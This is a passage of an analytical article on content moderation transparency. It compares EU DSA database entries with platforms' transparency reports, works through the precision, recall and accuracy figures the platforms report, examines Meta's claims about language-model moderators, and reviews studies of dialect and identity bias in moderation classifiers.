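Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630.27 million statements that eight social platforms filed for the second half of 2025, along with the platforms' first reports in the new format. They compared user numbers, how promptly the platforms filed, how much they used automation, and the actions they took on their own initiative or after formal notices. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already found contradictions between the statements and the reports, but the new format let the researchers compare them with software.

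The platforms labelled their use of automation very differently.

| Platform | Labels in the database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Similar share |
| Facebook, Instagram | None fully automated | Extensive automation |
| Pinterest | 99% with manual detection and a partially automated decision | Very high levels of full automation |
| X | Almost all manual | Some automation, in earlier reports |

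X's labels are hard to believe. Almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements concern synthetic media, such as deepfakes, and X dated nearly all its decisions to the day the user posted the item. For the labels to be right, moderators would have had to find and judge nearly every item within hours.

These labels largely determine the overall share. TikTok's fully automated statements make up about 24% of the 630 million. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest filed 64% of the total and labelled almost none of their decisions fully automated. Even if YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn had automated every decision, the share for the eight platforms would be about a third. If Pinterest alone had labelled its partially automated decisions fully automated, the share would rise by about 27 percentage points without any change in moderation.

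To make the sources comparable, Trujillo's team counted partially and fully automated decisions together and included only actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The sources then differed fairly little for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat. This suggests that Meta files as "partially automated" many actions that it reports elsewhere as automated.

Large gaps remained for Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn, whose reports showed far more automation than their database entries. Pinterest's gap was the largest, probably because it had marked detection as manual. The team measured the gaps with Cohen's h, a standard way to compare two proportions. For proportions *p* and *q*, it is the absolute difference between 2 arcsin √*p* and 2 arcsin √*q*. It is 0 when the two are equal and π (about 3.14) when one is 0% and the other 100%. For YouTube's advertisements it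 was 1.5, roughly the gap between 90% and 23%.

Some platforms also gave conflicting counts of their own moderation. The table shows actions they took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Database | Transparency report | Report divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
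| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

YouTube's two totals for advertisements almost match, but its two totals for user content differ by a factor of about 180. Because advertisements make up 94% of its database entries, an automation rate calculated from the database would mostly reflect how YouTube handles advertising.

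X files statements only about illegal content, so its 20.87 million actions under its own terms don't appear in the database. Some of the other gaps may be legitimate. For example, platforms don't need to send statements for bulk commercial spam but may include it in their totals. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that different teams within a company may handle the two disclosures and interpret the rules differently.

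For the same six months, TikTok has 169 million database entries, 259 million own-initiative actions in its new-format report and a headline figure of about 112 million removals. The headline figure is presumably smaller because it leaves out lesser measures and action against accounts.

Platforms' reports and database entries disagreed in both directions on how many actions followed formal notices of illegal content. Snapchat attributed 1,755,538 database entries to such notices but only 2,961 actions in its report, possibly because it filed ordinary user reports as formal notices. X reported 388,095 actions after notices but attributed none of its database entries to them. YouTube reported 84 actions prompted by trusted flaggers, which are approved expert organisations, but filed only one in the database.

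The law requires platforms to file statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the day of the decision and YouTube generally a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, and on 36 days it filed nothing. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. A researcher who downloaded the data too early would have missed many of the moderation decisions TikTok and X made that week.

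People often use user numbers to compare how heavily platforms moderate, but some of these numbers are implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo's team calculated a ceiling of about 28.5 million by adding every business and the average number of foreign tourists to the population. Google blamed unclear guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person across several devices, although the figure covers signed-in users.

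A flawed count of actions can distort the comparison even more. X filed 0.0034 statements per monthly EU user, compared with about 2 for Pinterest. Dividing X's 20.87 million reported actions by the same number of users would give a rate almost 100 times higher.

The researchers also scored each platform out of five for the quality of its reporting, giving most weight to missing information. X got 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its transparency report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the best report. The scores involve judgement. For example, Facebook got full marks for the consistency of its database entries, despite labelling no decision fully automated. The researchers propose remedies including clearer definitions of full and partial automation and automatic checks on reports before publication.

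### What the database showed around the 2024 elections

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to check whether platforms changed their moderation around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They analysed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms filed from March to October. Extra moderation effort should have produced more statements, or shorter delays between a post and the action against it.

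The team compared trends before the vote, between the vote and the Parliament's election of the Commission president in July, and afterwards. For most platforms, the number of statements grew slightly faster in the middle period, but the team found no clear shift in volume or speed. It also tested whether platforms had dealt with election posts after the event, and found no sign that they had.

The team then examined the eight sharpest spikes and could link only one to the elections. That spike came in September 2024, when LinkedIn removed a wave of comments from mid-July for election misinformation. It marked almost all these decisions as manual and filed them under the specific category for harm to elections. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reached the same conclusion.

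The other spikes were recorded in too little detail to explain them. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts in May 2024, but the recorded reason was too general to tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections. YouTube had a spike of entirely automated decisions in July and another of entirely manual ones in September, both involving advertisements. An automation share from a single month could therefore be misleading.

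In their risk assessments, platforms had described election measures such as closer monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools. To explain the mismatch, Tessa's team suggests that the platforms may have changed little, taken preventive steps that don't generate statements, or filed statements in categories too broad to reveal the change. The database can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

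Some entries were wrong. On one day TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements with a moderation date earlier than the date of the post. That was about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a study that selected unusually fast decisions could include many of them.

### Vague reasons

LinkedIn's spike was identifiable because the company chose a precise category. Platforms often choose a catch-all category, "scope of platform service", which covers matters as different as nudity, age limits, language and banned goods. Tessa and colleagues found that its average use was 42.68% in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023, and 41.04% in the last 100 days of their study. Between the two periods, YouTube and Snapchat cut their use considerably, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields that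 could have added detail.

Platforms have a reason to be vague, since a precise explanation takes more work and is easier to challenge. Ranucci and colleagues tested whether the form itself also encourages vagueness. They gave GPT-4.1, a language model, 447 policy documents from 31 large services and asked it to sort each passage into the database's 17 categories. It put 1,330 of its 6,225 assignments (21%) under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", more than under any specific category. The model had no legal risk or workload to avoid, so the form may be part of the cause.

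However, this test is weak evidence. One of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages by hand, and only about 30% of the specific categories the model assigned matched those labels. For the catch-all category, 12% matched.

The form itself provides better evidence. Its catch-all has subcategories for nudity, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with specific categories for child protection and unsafe products. Anything that breaks a specific rule breaches the terms too, so a platform that picks the catch-all isn't giving a false answer. The form also has no category for some ordinary rules, such as requiring sellers to verify their identity. Ranucci's team recommends a compulsory field for the kind of rule, extra categories for particular types of service and clearer boundaries between categories.

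For social platforms, the average of about 41% is a better guide to the share of statements that use a catch-all than the 99.8% given in the same paper. The 99.8% figure comes from a 2024 study by Kaushal and colleagues and is the share of statements that cite the platform's terms instead of a law. A statement can cite the terms and still name a specific violation.

### Why platforms automate

The number of posts makes automated detection unavoidable. TikTok's 42.2 billion videos in the second quarter of 2026 come to about 464 million a day. At 30 seconds each, watching them all would take about 480,000 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day.

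Volume alone does not explain automated decisions. TikTok removed about 2.1 million videos a day that quarter, and around 2,200 people a day working at the same speed could have checked every removal. TikTok would need more people to watch flagged videos that turned out to be harmless, but a company of its size could probably hire enough.

Cost and speed seem more important here. If a moderator costs $6 an hour, a 30-second check costs 5 cents. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, a language model checked a Bluesky post for 0.4 to 1.6 cents. A classifier is cheaper still. Software also acts sooner, and a harmful post keeps gaining views while it waits for a moderator. Meta's main safety figure, prevalence, is measured in views, so removing a post before anyone sees it improves that figure more than correctly removing it the next day. On TikTok, 92.7% of removals in the second quarter of 2026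 came within 24 hours of posting, according to allAfrica.

Legal deadlines add pressure. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for removal requests. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

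Finding identical copies on a large service in practice means hash matching, although the Act does not require software and a small platform could have a person read every request. The Act also shields platforms from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while a platform that misses the deadline risks action by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A platform with too many requests to examine in two days therefore has good reason to remove images before examining them. The EU's regulation on terrorist content sets a much shorter deadline, one hour after an order from a national authority, but an official has already judged the material by then.

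In a limited number of countries, local law requires Meta to restrict posts automatically and at scale, even posts that break none of its own rules. Meta's worldwide count of restrictions under local law fell from more than 84.6 million in the second half of 2024 to 35 million in the first half of 2025, mainly because automated blocking in Indonesia declined. Meta reports these restrictions separately from removals under its own rules.

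## How often automated moderation is wrong

The common template for DSA transparency reports has fields for the precision, recall and accuracy of platforms' automated systems. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone.

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures that eight platforms reported for the second half of 2025. Each company calculated its own.

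| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested items that broke a rule (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
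| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

The platforms did not report the last column, but it can be calculated from the other three. If a share *s* of the tested items broke a rule, missed violations make up *s* × (1 − recall) of the test, and wrongful actions make up *s* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. These are the only two kinds of error, so they add up to 1 − accuracy. For TikTok, 0.082 = *s* × 0.085, so *s* is about 96%. The LinkedIn and Pinterest results are rough because those platforms gave only two decimal places.

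Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy must come from different samples or use different definitions. With its precision and recall, at most about 11% of the decisions could be wrong, but an accuracy of 0.84 means that 16% were.

### Facebook's figures in a million posts

Facebook's accuracy of 1.00 is weak evidence of how well the software works. Suppose that 0.1% of posts break a rule, an assumption consistent with the table.

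| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 520 | 22 | 542 |
| Software leaves it up | 480 | 998,978 | 999,458 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, software with a recall of 0.52 catches 520 of them and misses 480. With a precision of 0.96, it acts on about 542 posts to catch those 520, so about 22 of its actions are wrongful. That is about 502 errors in a million decisions, or an accuracy of 0.9995, which rounds to 1.00. Software that removed nothing would make 1,000 errors and have an accuracy of 0.999.

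If 1% of posts broke a rule, the same precision and recall would mean 4,800 missed violations and about 217 wrongful actions. Accuracy would still be about 0.995.

Users can still report the 480 missed posts, and moderators can remove them. Meta also chose to miss more posts when it cut back automated enforcement in January 2025. That decision doesn't explain why Instagram's recall is so much higher than Facebook's, since the two share guidelines, moderators and infrastructure. The difference could come from what people post on each service or from how Meta drew the samples.

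### Why the platforms can't be ranked

TikTok's recall of 0.938 and Facebook's 0.52 may not be comparable, because the two companies appear to have tested their software on very different material. In a typical 1,000 of TikTok's test items, about 964 broke a rule. The software caught 904 of these, but it also acted on 22 of the 36 harmless items. Software that removed every item would have been 96% accurate, compared with 92% for TikTok's.

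Far fewer than 96% of TikTok videos break the rules. The company removed about 0.5% of uploads worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe. The test items were therefore probably posts that software or users had already flagged. On such a sample, recall measures the share of flagged violations that the software acted on. It leaves out violations that nobody flagged, which recall is supposed to count.

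About three quarters of Pinterest's and X's test items broke a rule, so their figures also don't seem to come from a broad sample of ordinary posts. Only the figures from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content look as if they could come from one.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the accuracy indicators that platforms publish under the DSA "essentially meaningless". Davy is a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety data at the design company Canva. The criticism is strong for recall but weaker for precision, because a platform can estimate precision without looking for content it missed.

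### YouTube's recall of 0.0015

YouTube reported that its software catches 15 in every 10,000 violations in user content. By its figures, a million items would contain about 10,800 violations, of which the software would catch 16. It would also wrongly act on two or three items. Switching the software off would therefore barely change the accuracy score.

The 0.15% figure is hard to believe if it means recall in the usual sense, the share of all violations that the software caught. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content in the EU over the six months. If software took half of them, with the stated precision, it acted correctly on about 13 million items. If those were only 0.15% of all violations, there were about 8.6 billion violations, or 18 for each of YouTube's 479 million EU users, most of whom probably post very little.

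Trujillo and colleagues don't report how YouTube defined recall, but several definitions could produce a number this low. Most likely, YouTube drew its sample from content that was still online. Suppose 30,000 of a million uploads break a rule and software removes 20,000 of them immediately, a true recall of 67%. About 1% of the remaining 980,000 items break a rule, and the software missed almost all of those. Recall measured on the remaining items would be close to zero however good the software was. This would also explain why about 1% of YouTube's test items were violations.

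YouTube may instead have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without a moderator, and compared those removals with all known violations, however they were found. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the six months before, counts actions that follow users' policy flags as "own initiative". The known violations could therefore include many that users found. But this explanation is weaker because YouTube's report for the second half of 2025 shows much more automation than its database entries do.

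Alternatively, 0.0015 may be the share of all items, rather than of violations, that software acted on. If so, true recall would be about 11%, given the reported precision and accuracy.

YouTube's recall for advertisements, 0.9996, was probably not measured on a random sample of the advertisements people see, because about 59% of those tested broke a rule, which is far too many for such a sample. YouTube also reported ranges instead of averages in parts of its data on automation, which is another reason to treat its totals as approximate.

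The European Commission has raised the quality of the data with the companies. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that very large platforms and national regulators met on 2 December to discuss data quality and inconsistencies between the two disclosures.

### From rates to numbers of posts

Even a small error rate affects many people on a large platform. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025 and automated 93.8% of the removals, or about 105 million. According to Mobile Marketing Reads, TikTok reported that 97.6% of these automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate. The other 2.4% come to nearly 14,000 wrongful removals a day, or about 2.5 million over the six months, which is about one for every 70 TikTok users in the EU.

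The total number of mistakes depends on which of TikTok's counts is right. At the same 97.6% accuracy rate, its fully automated entries in the EU database would include about 3.7 million mistakes. The 259 million own-initiative actions in its transparency report would include close to 6 million if software took 93.8% of them. But that accuracy rate may not apply to these larger counts.

Press coverage calls the 97.6% figure accuracy, but it matches the precision (the share of removals that were correct) in TikTok's EU data, where accuracy is 91.8%. This makes the figure hard to compare with earlier ones. For the first half of 2025, TikTok reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% on 27.8 million removals. If that was also precision, the share of removals that were wrongful tripled in six months, from 0.8% to 2.4%, and the number of wrongful removals rose more than tenfold, from about 220,000.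 But TikTok started counting comments in between and may also have changed the measure, so the software did not necessarily get worse.

The phrase "confirmed as accurate" also needs a definition. TikTok can't have rechecked all 105 million removals by hand, so it probably used a sample. If it instead counted every removal as correct unless someone successfully appealed it, the figure would be too high, because many people never appeal.

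TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos and restored 8.36 million (4.8%) after further review. This is a rough check because the figure covers only videos and includes removals by moderators. But it leaves out mistakes that nobody reviewed, so the true error rate for videos was probably above 4.8%.

If precision stayed at 97.6%, TikTok's automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 included about 2.3 million more mistakes.

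Applying each platform's stated precision to all the own-initiative actions in its transparency report gives about 29 million mistakes in the EU in the second half of 2025. Pinterest and Facebook would each account for about 7 million, TikTok for about 6 million and YouTube's user content for 4 million. The estimate assumes that moderators' decisions were as precise as the software's.

Meta reports lower precision worldwide than in the EU. In December 2025 it published the worldwide measure for the first time, reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of that year. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, compared with 4% on Facebook and 3% on Instagram in the EU. The EU figures cover automated moderation, while the worldwide ones cover all removals, including those that moderators decided. The gap could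 come from the moderators' decisions, from content outside the EU or from a difference in method.

Meta also stated that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This follows from the 90% precision figure, because Meta removed less than 1% of content and a tenth of that is less than 0.1%. The error rate among removals matters more to the people affected. At 90% precision, one in ten removals is a mistake, or 10 million in every 100 million.

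### Measuring what the software missed

Removal counts can't show whether a moderation system is getting better or worse. Davy points out that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter of late 2024, to 66.6 million. Users may have posted more such content, the software may have found more of it, or Meta may have started removing innocent posts. Successful appeals also more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the increase was mistaken, but appeals don't show how much.

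A platform can find out how often its automated moderation is wrong by having people label a random sample of posts. Criminologists have to survey victims to learn about unreported crime, as Davy notes, whereas a platform already holds every post. In 2019 an expert group that Facebook had commissioned asked it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these measures, although it already used them internally.

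To estimate recall, a platform has to sample from everything users uploaded, including what the software removed. Labellers then judge each sampled post without knowing what the software did, and the platform calculates the share of violations that the software caught.

Recall is hard to measure because violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten violations. To estimate a recall of about 0.52 to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a platform needs about 384 violations, so it has to label about 384,000 posts. At 30 seconds a post and $6 an hour, that takes 3,200 hours and costs about $19,000. Having two people check every post would double the cost. Large platforms can easily afford this, though a separate estimate for every rule and language would cost many times more.

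Reviewers can estimate recall with fewer checks by sampling more heavily where violations are common. In the earlier example of a million posts, the software correctly removed 520. Suppose that of the posts it left up, 10,000 had middling scores and about 989,000 had low ones. Reviewers check 1,000 of the middling posts and find 40 violations, which implies 400 in that group. They check 10,000 of the low-scoring posts and find one, which implies about 99 in that group. The estimate is therefore 499 missed violations and a recall of 51%, from 11,000 checks.

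The estimate is sensitive to the single violation that reviewers found among the low-scoring posts. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 57%, and if they had found two, 47%. Posts in new slang or unfamiliar languages also end up in this group, so a platform that skips reviewing it to save money will overestimate its recall.

The result also depends on whether the platform samples posts or views. Meta samples views to estimate prevalence. A system that catches only the few most viewed violations could have high recall by views and low recall by posts.

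Majumdar, Paul and colleagues independently tested moderation on a random sample of Bluesky posts. Recall, the share of violations a system catches, was 12% for Bluesky's own system and about two thirds for the best language model, far below most of the figures platforms report about themselves. Much of the gap probably arises because the test used ordinary posts instead of flagged ones. The sample contained only about 27 violations, so the model's true recall could be anywhere from about 48% to 81%.

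### Meta's comparison of language models with moderators

Meta went further in November 2026, claiming that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more real violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's statement from the *Guardian*. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that the systems are language models and that the results come from tests since March.

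The statement doesn't define "mistake," and the result depends on the definition. Suppose moderators judge a batch of posts that contains 1,000 violations. They remove 700 of these, miss 300 and wrongly remove 100 other posts. A model that finds 10% more violations removes 770 and misses 230. The number of posts it wrongly removes depends on which measure of mistakes fell by 13%.

| What fell by 13% | Wrongful removals | Precision |
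|---|---|---|
| Moderators, for comparison | 100 | 87.5% |
| The number of wrongful removals | 87 | 89.8% |
| The share of removals that were wrong | 94 | 89.1% |
| All errors, including missed violations | 118 | 86.7% |

On the last reading, the model wrongly removes 18% more posts than the moderators did, even though both of Meta's percentages are correct. Meta refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which fits the other readings better, but a published table of errors would show which reading is right.

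In its March 2026 account of the rollout, Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This gives some idea of who judged the answers, but Meta doesn't describe the sample of posts. If the posts came from moderators' normal queues, they were mostly doubtful cases, because software had already handled the obvious ones. A model that did better than moderators on those might do better or worse than them on other posts. If the model also got easy posts that the moderators never saw, the comparison favoured the model.

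An average can also combine very different results for different rules. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta's AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. If that rule is part of the 13% average, the improvement on some others must have been smaller than 13%, and on some the model may have done worse than people. The Decoder also reports that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, and results for one model may not apply to the other.

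Employees who spoke to the press say that harmless posts disappear and that the systems misread nuance, especially outside English. Both they and Meta could be right, since 13% fewer mistakes still leaves 87% of them. If the new systems make 15% more decisions than the people they replace, the total number of mistakes stays about the same, and beyond that it rises. The employees' accounts are anonymous and include no error rate, so they can't disprove Meta's claim.

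When Meta announced its plans in March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked it to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) also offered to assess the systems independently. They expected real benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

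### When people disagree about the right answer

The right label for a known child abuse image is rarely in doubt, but two careful moderators can disagree about an insult between friends or a joke about a politician. One may have seen the surrounding conversation when the other had not, or the rule may leave room for judgement.

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed the increases largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples, so the posts themselves may have been no worse than before. The same change in labelling could raise or lower the measured precision and recall of moderation software even if the software stayed the same.

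Small labelling errors distort measurements most when violations are rare. Suppose a platform labels a random sample of 100,000 posts, 100 of which break a rule, and its labellers are right 99% of the time. They identify 99 of the violations but also label 999 harmless posts as violations, so measured prevalence is 1.1% instead of 0.1%. If the software caught 52 of the 100 real violations and left the harmless posts alone, its true recall would be 52%, but its measured recall would be under 5% because the 999 mislabelled posts would count as misses. A very low recall like YouTube's could therefore come partly from labelling errors.

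If a second person checks every post, a violation counts only when both agree, and the two make mistakes independently, the 999 false violations fall to about 10. On ambiguous posts their mistakes often won't be independent, because the same missing context or unclear sentence in the policy misleads both. A third reviewer who settles disagreements won't catch a mistake that the first two share, because they agreed on it.

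Language models can also make these mistakes. The Decoder reports that Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers have habitually removed a certain kind of satire, a model can learn to do the same, and a test that uses experienced reviewers as the standard may score the removal as correct. The same test counts the model's decision as a mistake when the model is right and the reviewers are wrong. Such a test can therefore overstate or understate a model's accuracy.

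A platform could publish how often its reviewers agree with one another as well as how often the software agrees with them. If two experienced reviewers agreed on only 85% of a set of borderline posts, a model that matched one of them on 85% would be doing about as well as a second reviewer, and the disagreement on the other 15% could be due to an unclear rule as much as to the model's mistakes.

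Agreement on the label also doesn't make the rule a good one. Davy defines precision and recall relative to the platform's own rules. If a platform banned all photos of breastfeeding, software that removed every such photo and nothing else would have perfect precision and recall.

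## Whose posts are misjudged: language, dialect and identity

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Software can fail a group by removing its members' harmless posts or by missing abuse aimed at the group. Researchers usually measure the first failure as the share of harmless posts the software flags, and the second as the share of abusive posts it misses. The first measure differs from precision, which covers only the posts the software acted on.

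The same group can suffer both wrongful removals and missed abuse, and reducing one can increase the other. If a platform raises its threshold for removal to keep a dialect's ordinary posts up, it also misses more abuse written in that dialect.

### Where the bias comes from

Classifiers learn from people's labels, so if labellers find a dialect rude, the classifier learns to treat it as rude. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked online workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them, 42.5% of the answers were yes. The figure was 33.1% among other workers who were told the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Some of these workers may have answered no to avoid seeming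 prejudiced. Still, collecting labels without this information will produce more "offensive" labels for the same tweets.

Classifiers can also mistake words that name a group for signs of abuse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes earlier work on Google's Perspective API, which gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man" because many of the training comments that contained "gay" were abusive. If, for example, 80 of the 100 training comments containing a word are abusive, compared with 5% of all other comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word alone as strong evidence of abuse.

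The third cause is thin training data. A model trained on few examples of a language has little to teach it how speakers insult one another or joke. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested Qwen3Guard, an open moderation model whose developers say it covers 119 languages. Its larger version missed 9% of implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs, swearing or open insults) in English and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it. Neither English nor Hindi resources cover such text well.

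### One threshold, different error rates

A platform can apply the same threshold to everyone and still treat groups differently. If a classifier gives one group's harmless posts somewhat higher scores than another's, a larger share of that group's harmless posts can cross the threshold and be wrongly flagged.

| Removal threshold | Group A: harmless posts removed | Group B: harmless posts removed |
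|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |

At a threshold of 0.9, group B loses 4% of its harmless posts and group A loses 1%. Raising the threshold reduces these losses for both groups, but in this example the ratio between them grows. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an open toxicity model, which wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often than posts in standard American English whatever the threshold.

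A separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates. But the platform would have to guess each author's dialect or ethnicity, and it would catch less of the abuse written in that dialect, some of it aimed at the group's own members.

Separate thresholds are easier to apply to languages, because software can usually identify them. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless examples ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 42% of the harmless French examples and 58% of the Portuguese ones. It missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. Portuguese speakers would lose more harmless posts, and French speakers would get less protection. Separate thresholds could even out the error rates, but the classifier would still perform poorly in both languages because it barely ranked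 hateful examples above harmless ones.

### The 2019 studies of African American English

Sap's team used two public sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled, one with about 25,000 tweets and the other with about 100,000. They inferred each tweet's dialect with a language model built from tweet locations and US census data. In the smaller set, AAE tweets were much more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

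The team then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets not used in training. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English.

The first classifier was still more accurate on AAE tweets overall (94.3%, against 87.5%), presumably because most AAE tweets in the set were labelled "offensive" and the classifier nearly always predicted that label. The 46.3% figure may be too low, because it was calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct. If some of the AAE tweets they labelled offensive were harmless, the classifier's mistakes on those tweets were counted as correct.

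Inferred dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race, so the team also applied the classifiers to 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by Black authors as offensive.

Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, including the two that Sap's team used, so the studies are not fully independent. They compared 1.1 million tweets by users whose language resembled that of Black Americans with 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of white Americans. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged the first group's tweets more often. In one they flagged the second group's more often, and in one there was no clear difference. The largest gap came from a classifier that labelled 17.3% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's.

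The study measured how often software flagged each group's tweets, but it couldn't show how often the software was wrong because nobody had labelled those 15.6 million tweets. Part of the gap could come from differences in vocabulary, so the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word, such as a common sexist insult. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear. The researchers also expected white users to post more racist abuse, which should have pushed the gap in the opposite direction.

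Both teams showed that ordinary training methods can produce this bias. They built their own classifiers from public data, so their results don't show the error rates of the systems that Twitter or Facebook used. The problem also appears in filters newer than those 2019 classifiers. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter's rate of blocking harmless prompts was 28 percentage points higher for Chicano English than for standard American English. A comparable amount of misspelling didn't explain the gaps, and there was almost no gap for Indian English.

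### Commercial moderation services

Many smaller platforms rent moderation software from large companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024, sending more than five million queries in English. The table compares two of their four test sets. HateXplain contains short posts written by people, many with slurs, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences in which any hate is expressed indirectly. Each set was about half hateful and half harmless.

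| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

The services flagged many harmless posts that contained crude words and missed much of the hate that contained none. The reported 33% miss rate for OpenAI's service is probably too low, because the 70.3% accuracy that the study reports for the same test implies that the service missed about 54%.

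These percentages would differ on a real platform, where most posts are harmless and the platform sets its own thresholds. Comparisons between groups are more informative. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Half of the sentences were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The groups' test sentences may differ in difficulty, so the team also swapped identity words within otherwise identical sentences. Replacing a majority group's name with "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.6 would score 0.84 and cross a removal threshold of 0.8. The average increase across all the LGBTQ terms was 0.05, and terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white".

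That last result can also mean that software misses abuse against Latino users, though it looks favourable to them. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people, possibly because training data contains few such examples. In a sample of the misses they analysed, words like "lucky" and "health" had pushed hateful sentences towards a harmless score.

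### What language models get wrong

LLMs do better on standard tests, but they treat groups differently. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four recent models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English examples. The models' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful examples caught and the share of harmless ones left alone) was between 95.3% and 96.6%.

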